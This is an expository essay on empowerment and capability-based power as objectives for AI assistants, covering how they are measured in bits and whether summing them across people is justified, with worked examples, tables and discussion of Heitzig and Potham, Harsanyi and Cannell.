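# Summing empowerment across people as an AI objective

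## How one person's control is measured in bits

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can change what happens next. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 as a drive for artificial agents without a particular task, and they took its unit, the bit, from the theory of communication. Since about 2016, a number of researchers have applied the measure to people instead, proposing AI assistants that try to keep a user's empowerment high so that the user can do whatever they want without the assistant having to work out what that is. When an assistant serves a household or a city, each person has a separate empowerment value, and the designer has to decide how to combine them. The simplest way is to add them and maximise the total, much as a utilitarian does with happiness.

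Whether that is a good idea depends a great deal on what the numbers are, so the measure for a single person comes first.

### Channel capacity

Suppose a person takes an action, A, and the world later ends up in some state, S. The modeller chooses what the state describes, such as which room the person is in or whether a light is on. For each action, every possible later state has some probability. Information theorists call the full table of these probabilities a channel, with the action as its input and the state as its output.

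The entropy of S, written H(S), is the uncertainty about where things will end up. It is 0 bits if the result is certain, 1 bit for a fair coin and 3 bits for eight equally likely rooms; in general it is −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s), summed over the possible states. The conditional entropy H(S | A) is the uncertainty left over for someone who knows which action the person took. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

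MI(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, interprets mutual information as variety combined with control. The first term is large when many different things can happen, and the second is small when the person's action determines which one does. A sailor adrift in a storm may end up in any of a thousand places, but nothing he does affects which one, so the mutual information is close to zero.

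Mutual information also depends on how the person happens to behave. Someone who always walks to the kitchen generates none at all, however many doors stand open. Channel capacity removes that dependence by taking the best case: it is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing actions could produce. Empowerment is simply this capacity, for the channel that runs from a person's possible actions to later states of the world:

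E = max over p(a) of MI(A; S)

Here p(a) is the probability that the person picks action a. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, stress that the p(a) that achieves the maximum is used to score the situation, and the person doesn't have to choose actions with those probabilities. An "action" can also be a sequence of moves, in which case S is the state at the end of the sequence.

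A person who can reach any of eight rooms with certainty has 3 bits of control. The action determines the room, so H(S | A) is zero, and H(S) is largest when the person visits all eight equally often, which gives log₂ 8 = 3 bits. In general, an option count of k, meaning k outcomes the person can bring about with certainty, gives log₂ k bits, so one bit is a certain choice between two outcomes. Doubling the number of rooms adds one bit, but a second door into a room the person could already reach adds nothing.

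Suppose a button with two settings misfires 10% of the time and gives the other outcome. The person does best by choosing each setting half the time, so H(S) is 1 bit. Once the setting is known, the remaining uncertainty about the outcome is that of a coin with a 10% chance of tails, about 0.47 bits. The empowerment is therefore about 0.53 bits. One failure in ten removes almost half a bit because a misfire looks the same as a success with the other setting. If a misfire only lit a red lamp, the empowerment would be 0.9 bits. A button that misfires half the time gives 0 bits, while one that misfires every time gives a full bit because the setting still determines the outcome.

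### What a person could do and what a person does

Capacity is hard to compute outside small worlds. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm computes it exactly when the channel can be written as a table, but it does not scale to large sets of states and actions or to long stretches of time. Researchers who train assistants have therefore often dropped the maximisation. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) define *effective empowerment* as the mutual information between the person's actions and later states under the way the person and the robot actually behave. They take the later state at a random future moment, with near moments likelier than far ones, and add up the mutual information over time with a discount. This quantity can be estimated from samples of current behaviour alone. Recent work uses approximations of it as the assistant's objective,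 according to Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. They call effective empowerment simply "empowerment", so the meaning of the word varies between papers.

Effective empowerment can be much lower than empowerment. If the person with eight rooms only ever uses two of them, equally often, their effective empowerment is 1 bit, while their empowerment is still 3 bits. Myers and colleagues count this as an advantage, because the assistant then helps the person reach the states they want rather than the others. They also prove that maximising effective empowerment over a long enough horizon guarantees the person a minimum average reward. The proof relies on fairly strong assumptions: the person's rewards are spread evenly over all possible states, every state is reachable, and the person chooses better actions more often, according to a fixed statistical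 rule.

One drawback of effective empowerment is that the score changes only once the person's behaviour does, so somebody who stopped trying a locked door years ago gains nothing on the day the assistant unlocks it. Another is that a person who acts at random can score higher than one who knows exactly what they want and gets it.

### Counting attainable goals

Neither version includes goals. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) think this is a mistake, since being able to attain goals is arguably a key part of what people mean by power. Their alternative, capability-based power, is also measured in bits, and they define it in stages.

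The calculation starts from a list of goals the person could conceivably have. Each goal is defined as the set of states in which it counts as attained, such as all the states in which the person is in the garden. The robot needs a model of how the person would behave under each goal, but it holds no belief about which goal is the real one.

For each goal, the robot then computes a capability C, the discounted probability that the person attains it. It works backwards from the final states, where C is 0 if the person has not attained the goal. C is 1 in any state where they have. In every other state, C is a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, times the average C of the states that may come next. With γ = 0.9, a goal that the person is sure to reach in two steps has C = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If they have only an even chance of reaching it, C is half that.

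The person's power I is then a sum over all the goals on the list:

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ, with ζ > 1

Heitzig and Potham derive this shape from axioms. The formula is a sum because the labels of goals must not matter, a goal the person cannot reach must add nothing, and an independence condition must hold. Each term is a power of C because slowing everything down equally must not change which of two situations ranks higher. The logarithm is needed because the scores of two unrelated games must add when one person plays both. The exponent exceeds 1 because an axiom favours reliability, so that one goal the person can count on is worth more than two they might get. The axioms constrain the form of C less tightly, and Heitzig and Potham say they made the pragmatic choice of the simplest function allowed.

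If the person can attain any of k goals for sure (ignoring the discount), then I = log₂ k, so the eight rooms give 3 bits on this measure too. The two measures differ when outcomes depend on chance. In an earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) compare a choice between two certain outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses. Suppose the first toss leads to outcome *a* or *b* and the second to *c* or *d*. Anyone who sees the outcome can tell which toss the person chose, so the choice carries 1 bit of empowerment. But the person can attain each outcome with a probability of at most one half, so at ζ = 2 the sum is 4 × (½)² = 1, which gives log₂ 1 = 0 bits of power.

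The same arithmetic for the other cases, with ζ = 2, no discounting, and each final outcome as one goal, gives this:

| Situation | Empowerment (bits) | Capability-based power (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Sure choice among eight rooms | 3 | 3 |
| Two-way button that always works | 1 | 1 |
| Two-way button that misfires 10% of the time | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Choice between two coin tosses over four outcomes | 1 | 0 |
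| One fixed outcome whatever the person does | 0 | 0 |
| One coin toss whatever the person does | 0 | −1 |

The measures even disagree about order. An assistant that maximises empowerment would swap the slightly faulty button for the pair of coin tosses, and one that maximises capability-based power would do the reverse. For most purposes the second seems the better trade. Still, the zero depends on the list of goals: if all the person cares about is whether the result falls in the first pair or the second, then there are two goals, both certain, and the power is 1 bit. (How finely one divides the world changes both scores, a problem in its own right once one compares people.)

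The value in the last row is meant to be negative. Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2 because it makes the scale symmetric. A person who fully determines which of k outcomes occurs scores log₂ k, and if chance alone determines the outcome, the person scores −log₂ k. Negative values arise only when no goal counts as attained at the outset, as in the table. Their main set-up requires every state to satisfy at least one goal, so power never falls below zero.

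Capability also falls when people make mistakes, but capacity does not reflect this. Heitzig and Potham calculate how many options a robot should offer someone who becomes less likely to pick the intended one as the menu grows. The best number is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably the person chooses. At β = 3 and ζ = 2, that is 19 options, and the person gets the one they meant a little over half the time. Empowerment, by contrast, keeps rising as options are added.

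### What links the two measures

Heitzig and Potham prove that, for one-shot choices, power is never lower than empowerment if ζ is 1, every outcome is a goal and the person is fully rational. As the coin tosses show, we can infer little from this about how the two measures compare at the values of ζ they recommend.

A more general result comes from a preprint dated November 2026 that Heitzig wrote with two others. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, put a third quantity between the two. Goal revelation is the mutual information between the person's goal and the course of events, or how many bits an onlooker could learn about what the person was after. They prove a chain of inequalities:

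floor set by power ≤ goal revelation ≤ influence actually exercised ≤ empowerment

The first link holds because an onlooker who sees what a person got can guess that they wanted it, and this guess is usually right if the person usually gets what they pursue. Fano's inequality, a standard result, converts the rate of correct guesses into bits, provided the goals exclude one another and are equally likely beforehand. The second link holds because a goal can affect the world only through the person's actions. The influence actually exercised is similar to effective empowerment, but adapted to a person who watches the results as they go. The last link holds because capacity is the maximum over many ways of behaving, and the person's actual behaviour is one of them.

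So a guarantee of high power also guarantees some empowerment, but high empowerment doesn't guarantee high power, as a simple example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues shows. A person has three time steps and wants to get into one of four rooms. Nearby is a board with seven switches, which is irrelevant to the person's goals. The robot can either unlock the rooms and freeze the board, or lock the rooms and let the board work. With the board working, the person can do eight distinguishable things at each step (flip one of seven switches, or wait), which makes 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. With the rooms unlocked, the person can enter one of four rooms at one of three times, or stay put, which makes 13 histories, or about 3.70 bits. A robot that maximises empowerment therefore locks the person out of every room they might want and leaves them with the switches. Adding switches or time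 steps widens the gap without limit.

This version of empowerment counts whole histories, while Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv counted only end states, but the example still holds. Three steps at the board can produce 64 different settings (6 bits), while unlocking the rooms gives the person five places to end up in (2.3 bits). Somebody has to draw up the list of goals, and it should include the switch settings if some people like flipping switches.

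Revelation also has a flaw. Suppose a person using a device attains either of two goals 90% of the time and otherwise ends in a neutral failure. If the device's two controls are swapped without the person knowing, an onlooker still learns 0.9 bits about what the person wanted, even though the person never gets it. This is the same problem as the reversed button, and empowerment has it too.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also generated 50,000 random one-step situations, in 1,000 sets of 50, and the chain held in all of them. Average empowerment was 0.585 bits and average revelation 0.497. Within a set, the situation with the most empowerment also had the most revelation 57.8% of the time. A random pick from 50 would match 2% of the time, so their comparison to a coin flip understates the agreement. The measures agree rather well when every outcome is somebody's possible goal, as was true by design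 in these simulations. They diverge when a person can control many things that nobody cares about.

According to the paper's disclosure, Anthropic's Claude, an AI model, drafted the text and carried out the derivations under one author's direction, and other AI instances looked for errors. The switchboard example, at least, is small enough to check by hand.

### Assistants for one person

In early work from 2016, Christian Guckelsberger, Christoph Salge and Simon Colton designed a computer-controlled game companion whose objective combined the player's empowerment with its own. According to Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, Salge and Polani's 2017 paper *Empowerment as Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* proposes replacing Asimov's verbal laws with three rules of thumb about empowerment, one of which is to keep the human's empowerment high.

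Three years later, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) reported in *AvE* what was, to their knowledge, the first test with real users. They trained assistants on a reward that added a general term, for things like avoiding collisions, to a weighted estimate of the human's empowerment. They illustrate the idea with a robot that operates four doors. If the robot tries to infer the person's destination, it may open the wrong door, whereas if it maximises the person's empowerment, it opens the two doors that lead somewhere new. It leaves the other two shut because one is too small for the person and the other leads to a place they can already reach.

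In a simulated grid world, heavy blocks trapped a computer-controlled "human" who was trying to reach a goal square, and the robot could move the blocks. With the human boxed in at the centre, a robot that inferred the goal from two candidates succeeded every time if the true goal was among them, in 2.57 steps on average. Success fell to 55% if the true goal was not among the candidates, and to 50% if the robot treated every square as a possible goal, usually because the robot put a block on the goal. The empowerment robot succeeded in every trial but was slower, taking 4.8 steps. With the human in a corner, the gap in success was much smaller, and inference always succeeded at least 90% of the time. The case for empowerment is therefore strongest when the robot is likely to be wrong about what the person wants.

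Exact capacity was too slow to compute for the trial in which people tried to land a simulated spacecraft, so Du and colleagues instead used the variance of the final states reached by random actions. They report that using this crude substitute still raised users' success rate. Myers and colleagues later replaced such substitutes with learned representations of where the person's actions tend to lead. They report better results than earlier methods in a harder version of the grid world, and they extended the approach to Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game.

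Each of these assistants served one person. Adding a second person complicates even the definition of empowerment, because what one person's actions can achieve then depends on what the other person does. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the single-agent formula does not extend directly to several interacting agents. Yang and colleagues also show that an assistant serving one user can disempower a bystander, someone who shares the environment but whom the assistant does not serve.

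Even if each person's score were clear, the robot would still need a way to combine the scores. With one person, the scale hardly matters. A robot that can give someone either 8 rooms or 16 will choose 16 whether it counts rooms or bits, at least when outcomes are certain. With two people, the scale can change the choice. Suppose one plan gives each person 8 rooms of their own, and another gives the first person 32 rooms and leaves the second locked in a single room. The equal plan has the higher total in bits, 6 to 5, but the unequal plan has the higher total in rooms, 33 to 16. A robot that looked only at the worse-off person would also choose the equal plan. It would still do so if the unequal plan gave the first person a million rooms, even though the unequal plan would then have the higher total in bits. The definition of empowerment does not settle which of these rules the robot should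 follow.

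## The sum of bits as an objective

Suppose n people share a world, and in state s person i has Eᵢ(s) bits of empowerment. Summed empowerment, or simply the sum, is

U(s) = E₁(s) + E₂(s) + … + Eₙ(s)

with the same weight for everyone. The E's can also stand for effective empowerment or capability-based power, as long as everyone's score is of the same kind.

An assistant acts over time and can rarely be sure of the results, so it needs a score for its whole way of acting. The standard approach is to count U(s) as a reward at every step, shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, and average over everything that might happen. If π is the assistant's policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, the objective is

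J(π) = expected value of [U(s₀) + γ U(s₁) + γ² U(s₂) + …]

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* uses this discounted total for one person at a time. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham used the same form for their aggregate of many people's power.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and the assistant can unlock a door at once, giving Ann one extra bit at every step from now on. This adds 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 to the objective. Alternatively, the assistant can spend two steps building a ramp that gives Ben one extra bit at every step from then on. This adds 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, so the assistant unlocks the door. If the ramp gave Ben two bits, it would add 16.2, and the assistant would build it if the chance of success were above about 62%.

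The policy affects J both by helping determine which states come about and by changing how much control a person has within a state. For example, someone facing a locked door has more control if the assistant opens doors on request.

Because J contains only sums and averages, adding up everyone's bits at each moment and then summing over time gives the same result as adding up each person's bits over time and then summing over people. With most other rules, the order matters. Heitzig and Potham combine people first and moments second, and they describe the reverse order as an alternative that gives a different objective. They chose their order mostly for practical reasons, one being that a score for everyone's present power can serve as a reward in training.

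### The same ranking as a product of options

If Ann has k₁ options and Ben has k₂, their bits add up to log₂ k₁ + log₂ k₂, which equals log₂(k₁ × k₂). Because the logarithm rises with the number inside it, one state has a higher sum of bits than another exactly when it has a higher product of option counts. If Ann and Ben both have 8 options, the product is 64 and the sum is 6 bits. When outcomes are uncertain, 2 to the power of a person's bits gives an effective number of options, so the two-way button that misfires 10% of the time provides about 1.4 effective options.

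Economists know this product from John Nash, who argued from a few axioms in 1950 that two bargainers should choose the deal with the largest product of their gains, measured from what each would have without a deal. Later economists applied the product to whole populations, often as a compromise between the largest total and the best result for the worst-off person. Ranking outcomes by the sum of bits therefore applies the utilitarian rule to bits, and gives the same order as applying Nash's rule to options.

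Summing bits lacks an important feature of Nash's rule, though. Under Nash's rule, if one bargainer gains nothing, the product is zero, so any deal in which both gain something is better. But a person with no control still has one possible outcome, whatever happens, and so contributes a factor of 1. If Ben has 128 options and Ann has 1, their product is 128, which is higher than the 64 they would get with 8 options each.

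The equivalence also holds only for states, not for gambles between them. A certain product of 64 is worth 6 bits, while a coin toss between products of 1 and 1,024 is worth 5 bits on average. An assistant that maximises expected bits would therefore avoid the toss, while one that maximises the expected product would take it, because the toss has an expected product of 512.5.

### Three totals for the same two people

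An unequal plan gives Ann 2 options and Ben 32, while an equal plan gives them 8 each. All the options are certain, so k options again give I = log₂ k bits on either measure. The table compares the plans when a designer adds up option counts, bits, or −2^(−I). The last equals −1/k, so it is −1 for a person with one option and rises towards zero as options increase.

| What the designer adds up | Unequal plan (2 and 32 options) | Equal plan (8 and 8 options) | Higher total |
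|---|---|---|---|
| Option counts, k | 34 | 16 | Unequal plan |
| Bits, log₂ k | 6 | 6 | Tie |
| −2^(−I), or −1/k | −0.53 | −0.25 | Equal plan |

For a fixed number of people, the three totals rank plans the same way as the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means of the option counts, respectively. All three means are 8 under the equal plan. Under the unequal plan they are 17, 8 and about 3.8.

The last row shows the core of the bounded aggregate, the rule that Heitzig and Potham favour, with their inequality parameter ξ set to 1. Their full formula then converts the total back into bits, which cannot change the ranking and gives 0.91 for the unequal plan and 2 for the equal one.

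Each row is an equally weighted sum over people, so each could be called "utilitarian", including the one that comes from a rule designed to be strongly averse to inequality. Calling a rule "utilitarian" therefore doesn't identify it unless the quantity being summed is also specified.

### What the premises support

Heitzig and Potham do not argue for the sum, but somebody who wanted to defend it could start from several of their axioms.

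Anonymity means that swapping Ann's bits with Ben's leaves the score unchanged. This is hard to dispute for a city's traffic system, but less obviously right for an assistant Ann has bought, since she may reasonably expect it to put her ahead of her neighbours. But any unequal weights need a justification, and *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* notes that there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise.

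Independence requires that if Carla has the same number of bits under two plans, her number doesn't influence which plan ranks higher. This lets an assistant compare two plans for a street without measuring anyone who lives elsewhere. But anyone who dislikes large gaps between the most and least powerful will want to know how many bits Carla has. Independence is also especially worrying when applied to power, because some of Carla's bits may consist of control over Ann. Heitzig and Potham say they did not investigate people's capability to influence one another's power.

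Defending the sum also requires the premise that any gain counts, so that an extra bit for one person improves the score if nobody else loses. But some people may not want the extra bit. Jacob Cannell's 2022 essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* proposes that AI should empower people without needing a detailed model of their values, and several readers raised this objection in the comments. One pointed out that a person may want others to have power, may know that power corrupts, or may prefer to be unable to destroy the sun with a typo. Another cited the simulated spacecraft of Du and colleagues, in which a copilot that gave empowerment too much weight kept hovering when the pilot wanted to land, because a landed craft has fewer places to go.

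Cannell replied that the game was too short to be a fair test. He argued that if it included limited fuel and years of life after the landing, landing safely would be the empowering choice. He conceded that someone who buys an expensive meal to eat alone at home gives up future options for present pleasure, and that an AI that pursued only empowerment would always save the money. He would cover such cases with learned human values, which explains the "almost" in his title. The sum also has this problem because the individual scores have it.

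With three or more people, these premises (plus continuity) imply that the score must rank states by a total of the form f(I₁) + f(I₂) + … + f(Iₙ), where f is a rising function. Heitzig and Potham take this step from a classical theorem by Gérard Debreu. As with one person's power, they also require that slowing everything down equally must not alter the ranking. On their measure, a uniform delay takes the same number of bits from everyone, and only three kinds of f pass the test:

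- f(I) = 2^(ξI), which gives the sum of option counts when ξ = 1
- f(I) = I, which gives the sum of bits
- f(I) = −2^(−ξI), which gives the bounded aggregate

The three rows of the table are therefore the three remaining families, with ξ = 1 where a family has a parameter. Heitzig and Potham then exclude the first two with axioms against inequality and against unlimited trade-offs between people. Without those axioms, a defender has a good argument for summing some quantity across people, but still no argument that the quantity should be bits.

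One possible argument for the sum is that it has no inequality parameter to choose. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv complained that designers have to tweak ordinary utility functions case by case, and proposed empowerment as a more universal function. A designer who adopts it for that reason will not want another parameter to set. Heitzig and Potham have three, for aversion to inequality between people, to inequality over time and to uncertainty. For the last two, too, their axioms allow a plain discounted sum over time and a plain average over uncertain outcomes, but they choose curved versions to discourage uneven and risky paths.

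The sum of bits has no ξ to set, but using it still amounts to choosing a value of ξ, because the bounded aggregate ranks plans more and more as the sum does when ξ approaches zero. Suppose Ann and Ben each have 8 options, and Ann drops to 2. For the score to recover, Ben needs 32 options under the sum and about 40 under the bounded aggregate with ξ = 0.1. With ξ = 1, no number is enough. Simplicity is a fairly weak reason for choosing the sum over the other settings, and the designer still has to choose the discount factor, the time horizon and the description of the world.

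A better argument for the sum starts from independent parts of life. If what people can do in the kitchen has no effect on what they can do in the garden, each person's bits from the two places add up. Heitzig and Potham require the aggregate score to add up in the same way when there is only one person, and they note that they cannot require this for several people because their formula is not linear. If we do require it for several people, the score has to be the sum, because a continuous score that always adds across independent parts must be linear in everybody's bits, and anonymity makes the weights equal.

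Summing is practical because one assistant can run the kitchen and another the garden, each maximising its own total, without either knowing what the other has done. An egalitarian would dislike this, because if the kitchen assistant has given Ann 3 bits and Ben none, the garden assistant still has no reason to favour Ben.

The ranking by sum of bits is also stable when the modeller has miscounted. Suppose the modeller overlooked three light switches that Ann can set as she likes under both plans in the table. Her option count is then eight times higher in each plan, 16 instead of 2 and 64 instead of 8, while Ben's counts stay at 32 and 8. The sum of bits rises from 6 to 9 under both plans, so they remain tied. The other two rules reverse their rankings. The total of option counts is now 48 for the originally unequal plan and 72 for the originally equal plan, so the originally equal plan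 wins. The total of −1/k is now −0.09 and −0.14 respectively, so the originally unequal plan wins.

Among rules of the form f(I₁) + … + f(Iₙ), only the sum of bits always keeps the same ranking when Ann gets the same number of extra bits in every plan. For the ranking never to change, the rate at which her bits trade off against Ben's cannot depend on how many she has, so f must be a straight line. This stability is an advantage if the switches are an accident of how the modeller described the house. But if they give Ann real power, she is better off than the table shows, and a rule meant to help the person with less should take that into account. The stability also covers only adding a fixed number of bits per person, so a description that doubled all of Ann's bits could still change the result.

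### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for adding up utilities comes from the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 paper *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Harsanyi assumed that each person ranks gambles consistently, as defined by the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Each outcome can then be assigned a utility such that the person always chooses the gamble with the higher expected utility. He assumed that a social planner is consistent in the same way, and that the planner is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. From these assumptions he proved that the planner's utility must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

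The proof works because the planner's score for a gamble can depend only on the list of individual expected utilities. If a coin flip decides between two gambles, each person's expected utility is the average of their expected utilities under the two gambles, and the planner's score is the average of its two scores. A score with this property must be a linear function of the individual expected utilities. Equal weights also require a way to compare one person's utility with another's.

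The mathematics carries over to bits. If an AI ranks gambles consistently, and is indifferent whenever two gambles give each person the same expected number of bits, then it must maximise a weighted sum of bits. But that indifference is hard to justify. In Harsanyi's version, the planner defers to the people concerned, because each person's utility is defined so that its average matches their choices. Bits are not defined that way, so this justification does not extend to them.

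If a person can have 8 options for certain or toss a coin for either 64 options or 1, both choices are worth 3 bits on average. I think many people would take the 8 if losing the toss meant being stuck in a locked room.

 An AI that is indifferent between the two is not deferring to that choice.

The objective that the theorem supports therefore depends on how people feel about risk to their options. If their utility is −2^(−I), the certain 8 options score −0.125 and the toss scores about −0.51, so they take the certain options and Harsanyi's argument leads to the bottom row of the table. If their utility is the number of options, the certain options score 8 and the toss scores 32.5, so they take the toss and the argument leads to the top row. The argument leads to the sum of bits only for people who are indifferent between the toss and the certain options. Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised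 a related objection to Harsanyi's own argument, that numbers representing choices between gambles need not measure how well off anyone is.

A defender of the sum could appeal to the channel instead of preferences. Suppose the person sees how the coin lands before acting, and the later state includes a record of the toss. A plan for both cases then determines, on average, 3 bits of what happens, so the person's empowerment before the toss is exactly 3 bits. By this measure, the toss and the certain options provide the same amount of control. (Capability-based power gives a different answer. With ζ = 2 and no discounting, the toss offers 65 goals with a probability of one half each, which makes log₂(65/4), or about 4.0 bits.) Someone who believes that empowerment is what matters can therefore accept the indifference premise. But this defense requires them to believe that already, whereas Harsanyi's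 argument was appealing because it relied on what people themselves would choose.

### Who defends the plain total

A full defence of summing empowerment across a whole population is hard to find, though one may well exist. Heitzig and Potham consider the sum before moving to a rule they prefer. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* mentions adding a weighted share of the bystander's empowerment to the user's, but its main experiments do not pursue this objective, and it tries equal weights only as a "preliminary mitigation". In the forum thread *optimizing for agency*, one participant calls the empowerment of other agents a better target than giving the AI all the agency and hoping that people get some as a side effect, but this argument leaves open how to combine their scores.

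Cannell comes closest to proposing this objective. He argues that nearly every long-term goal requires much the same means, such as health, wealth, knowledge and influence. He wants the AI to empower humanity broadly, and perhaps animals and other agents, depending on how widely it recognises agency. When a reader worried about people who care only for their own power, he suggested empowering humanity as a whole, and acknowledged that this leaves open how to compute the aggregate. He was unsure whether that would take an approximate solution to the problem of governance, or whether it would be enough to treat everyone as "a single coordinated mega-agent". The mega-agent's score would be joint empowerment, the capacity from everyone's actions taken together, which in general differs from the sum of each person's empowerment.

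Cannell did reason with a total once, when a reader asked how such an AI would treat someone who no longer wanted to live after centuries of life. He answered that an AI devoted to that person's empowerment would never want them to give up, but one that served all of humanity might accept some such deaths, because they would hardly lower the "total empowerment of the human system". (Later in the discussion he argued, on other grounds, that a well-aligned AI would prevent suicide.) By the same arithmetic, if someone lost all their options against their will, a total over billions of people would fall just as little.

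## Whether a bit is the same amount for every person

Adding people's bits makes sense only if an extra bit for Ann is the same amount of empowerment as an extra bit for Ben. If the population is fixed, their totals don't need to be comparable. If an assistant takes one bit from Ann and gives Ben two, the sum rises by one, whether Ann started with 3 bits or 300. In his 1970 book *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*, Amartya Sen separated the comparability of differences, which the sum needs, from the comparability of levels. A rule that always helps the person with the least empowerment needs comparable levels, because it has to identify that person.

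Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers proved the converse in 1977. Suppose that only differences are comparable between people. Suppose also that a social ranking treats everyone alike, approves of any change that helps someone and hurts nobody, and compares two outcomes using only people's scores in those two. Then it must rank by the sum. Kevin Roberts worked out in 1980 which other rules become possible when levels are comparable too. It would be hard to use the 1977 theorem to defend the sum of bits, though. Zero bits means no control, whoever the person is, so the levels of bits seem at least as comparable as the differences.

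Switching from base-2 to natural logarithms multiplies everyone's score by about 0.69, which leaves the ranking of plans unchanged. Adding the same constant to Ann's score in every plan also leaves the ranking unchanged, as the example of the overlooked light switches showed. But multiplying Ann's score alone can change the ranking, and a modeller can accidentally do this by describing Ann's surroundings in more detail than Ben's.

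### The grain of the description

Suppose Ann can set a lamp to any of 256 barely distinguishable shades, which gives her 8 bits. Ben's only possible choice is whether to leave the house, and his door is locked, so he has 0 bits. The assistant can either unlock the door, which adds 1 bit, or give Ann's lamp a finer dimmer with 1,024 shades, which adds 2. An assistant that maximises the sum installs the dimmer. If the modeller had described the same house but recorded only whether the lamp was on or off, the dimmer would have added nothing and the assistant would have unlocked the door.

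A finer description cannot lower a person's empowerment, because a detailed record of the outcome contains at least as much information about the action as a rough one. The gains therefore go to the people whose surroundings the model describes in most detail. If Ann has several lamps, each is worth 1 bit when the model records only on and off, and 8 bits when it records shades. The finer model multiplies her total by eight and leaves Ben's unchanged.

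One way to limit this is to count only differences the person can perceive. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv originally measured the channel from an agent's actions to its own sensors, which has this effect. If Ann can reliably tell only every third shade apart, she has about 85 usable shades, or 6.4 bits, which is still more than six times Ben's score. Her score would also depend on her eyesight. Counting only what she perceives seems fair for a lamp, but less so for a bank account, which matters to her even when she isn't looking at it.

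The time horizon also affects people unequally. According to Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a person with |A| possible actions at each of T steps has at most T × log₂|A| bits of empowerment. This ceiling grows in proportion to the horizon, but how close a person gets to it depends on their surroundings. In the paper's switchboard example, a person gains 3 bits with every step, while a person with four rooms to enter gains less with each further step.

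Suppose Ann has the switchboard, while Ben and Carla each have four rooms of their own. The assistant can either free the board or unlock both sets of rooms. Counting whole histories, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do, gives these totals:

| Horizon | Board free (bits) | Both sets of rooms unlocked (bits) | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 3 | 4.6 | Rooms |
| 2 steps | 6 | 6.3 | Rooms |
| 3 steps | 9 | 7.4 | Board |
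| 10 steps | 30 | 10.7 | Board |

Counting only end states makes the gap smaller, because the board then levels off at 7 bits. The order still reverses, but at two steps instead of three. No horizon is obviously correct. A short horizon favours people whose actions have quick effects, and a long one favours people who can keep producing new combinations.

The ceiling also depends on how finely the model divides actions. If it records the angle of Ann's steering wheel in degrees and Ben's joystick only as left, right or straight, the ceilings are 8.5 and 1.6 bits per step. Dividing actions more finely adds bits only if the state description distinguishes their results. The ceiling depends on the length of a step too. A typist may press ten keys in the time it takes somebody with an eye tracker to select one letter, which makes the typist's ceiling ten times higher. The typist really is faster,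 but it would be strange to conclude that they have ten times as much control over their life.

### Who draws up the list of goals

Capability-based power, which counts attainable goals instead of distinguishable states, avoids part of the problem. If the only goals involving the lamp are to have enough light to read and enough darkness to sleep, Ann has 1 bit no matter how fine the dimmer is. Heitzig and Potham also chose their definition of a goal partly to make people comparable. Each goal is an event that either happens or doesn't, so a person's ability to attain it is a probability, and a 90% chance means the same for Ann as for Ben. Utilities have no natural scale like this, and a person with enormous utilities could dominate the total.

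The choice of discount factor raises the time horizon problem again. Heitzig and Potham's derivation uses one discounting rule for everybody, but the same rule can affect people very differently. Suppose Ann can choose among eight television channels, each one step away, and Ben among eight trades, each of which takes ten steps to learn. Each of them also has one goal that already holds. With ζ = 2 and γ = 0.9, Ann has 2.9 bits and Ben has 1.0. With γ = 0.99, Ann has 3.1 and Ben has 2.9. Ben's choice is arguably more important than Ann's in both cases.

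The list of goals causes more problems. Goal labels must not matter, so every entry counts equally. Someone who lists 64 arrangements of Ann's garden but only two careers for Ben has therefore decided how their interests compare. Heitzig and Potham warn that the list can distort the score through error or manipulation, since some goals have many more variations than others and some are much broader. According to Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a robot that maximises the score can also exploit the choice of list.

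As a remedy, Heitzig and Potham consider making every possible state of the world a goal. Nobody then has to write a list, and Ann and Ben automatically get the same one. The score also becomes easier to compute. If each state can come about in only one way, it follows from a single formula, which the robot applies backwards from the final states:

2^I(s) = 1 + γ^ζ Σ p(s′)^ζ 2^I(s′)

The sum is over the possible next states s′, and p(s′) is the probability of reaching s′ when the person aims for it. The 1 represents the current state, which the person has already reached. If a state can come about in several ways, the formula still applies, but each goal is then a particular course of events.

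The remedy removes the separate list, but the score still depends on how finely the world model divides states and time. The lamp's 256 shades are now 256 goals again. Somebody carried through ten successive states with no say scores log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits before discounting, because they are sure to "attain" all ten. Heitzig and Potham argued in 2025 against using single states as goals, partly because the resulting list "would not behave well under world model refinements". In the 2026 paper, they warn that getting the model's level of granularity wrong could lead to "wishful thinking".

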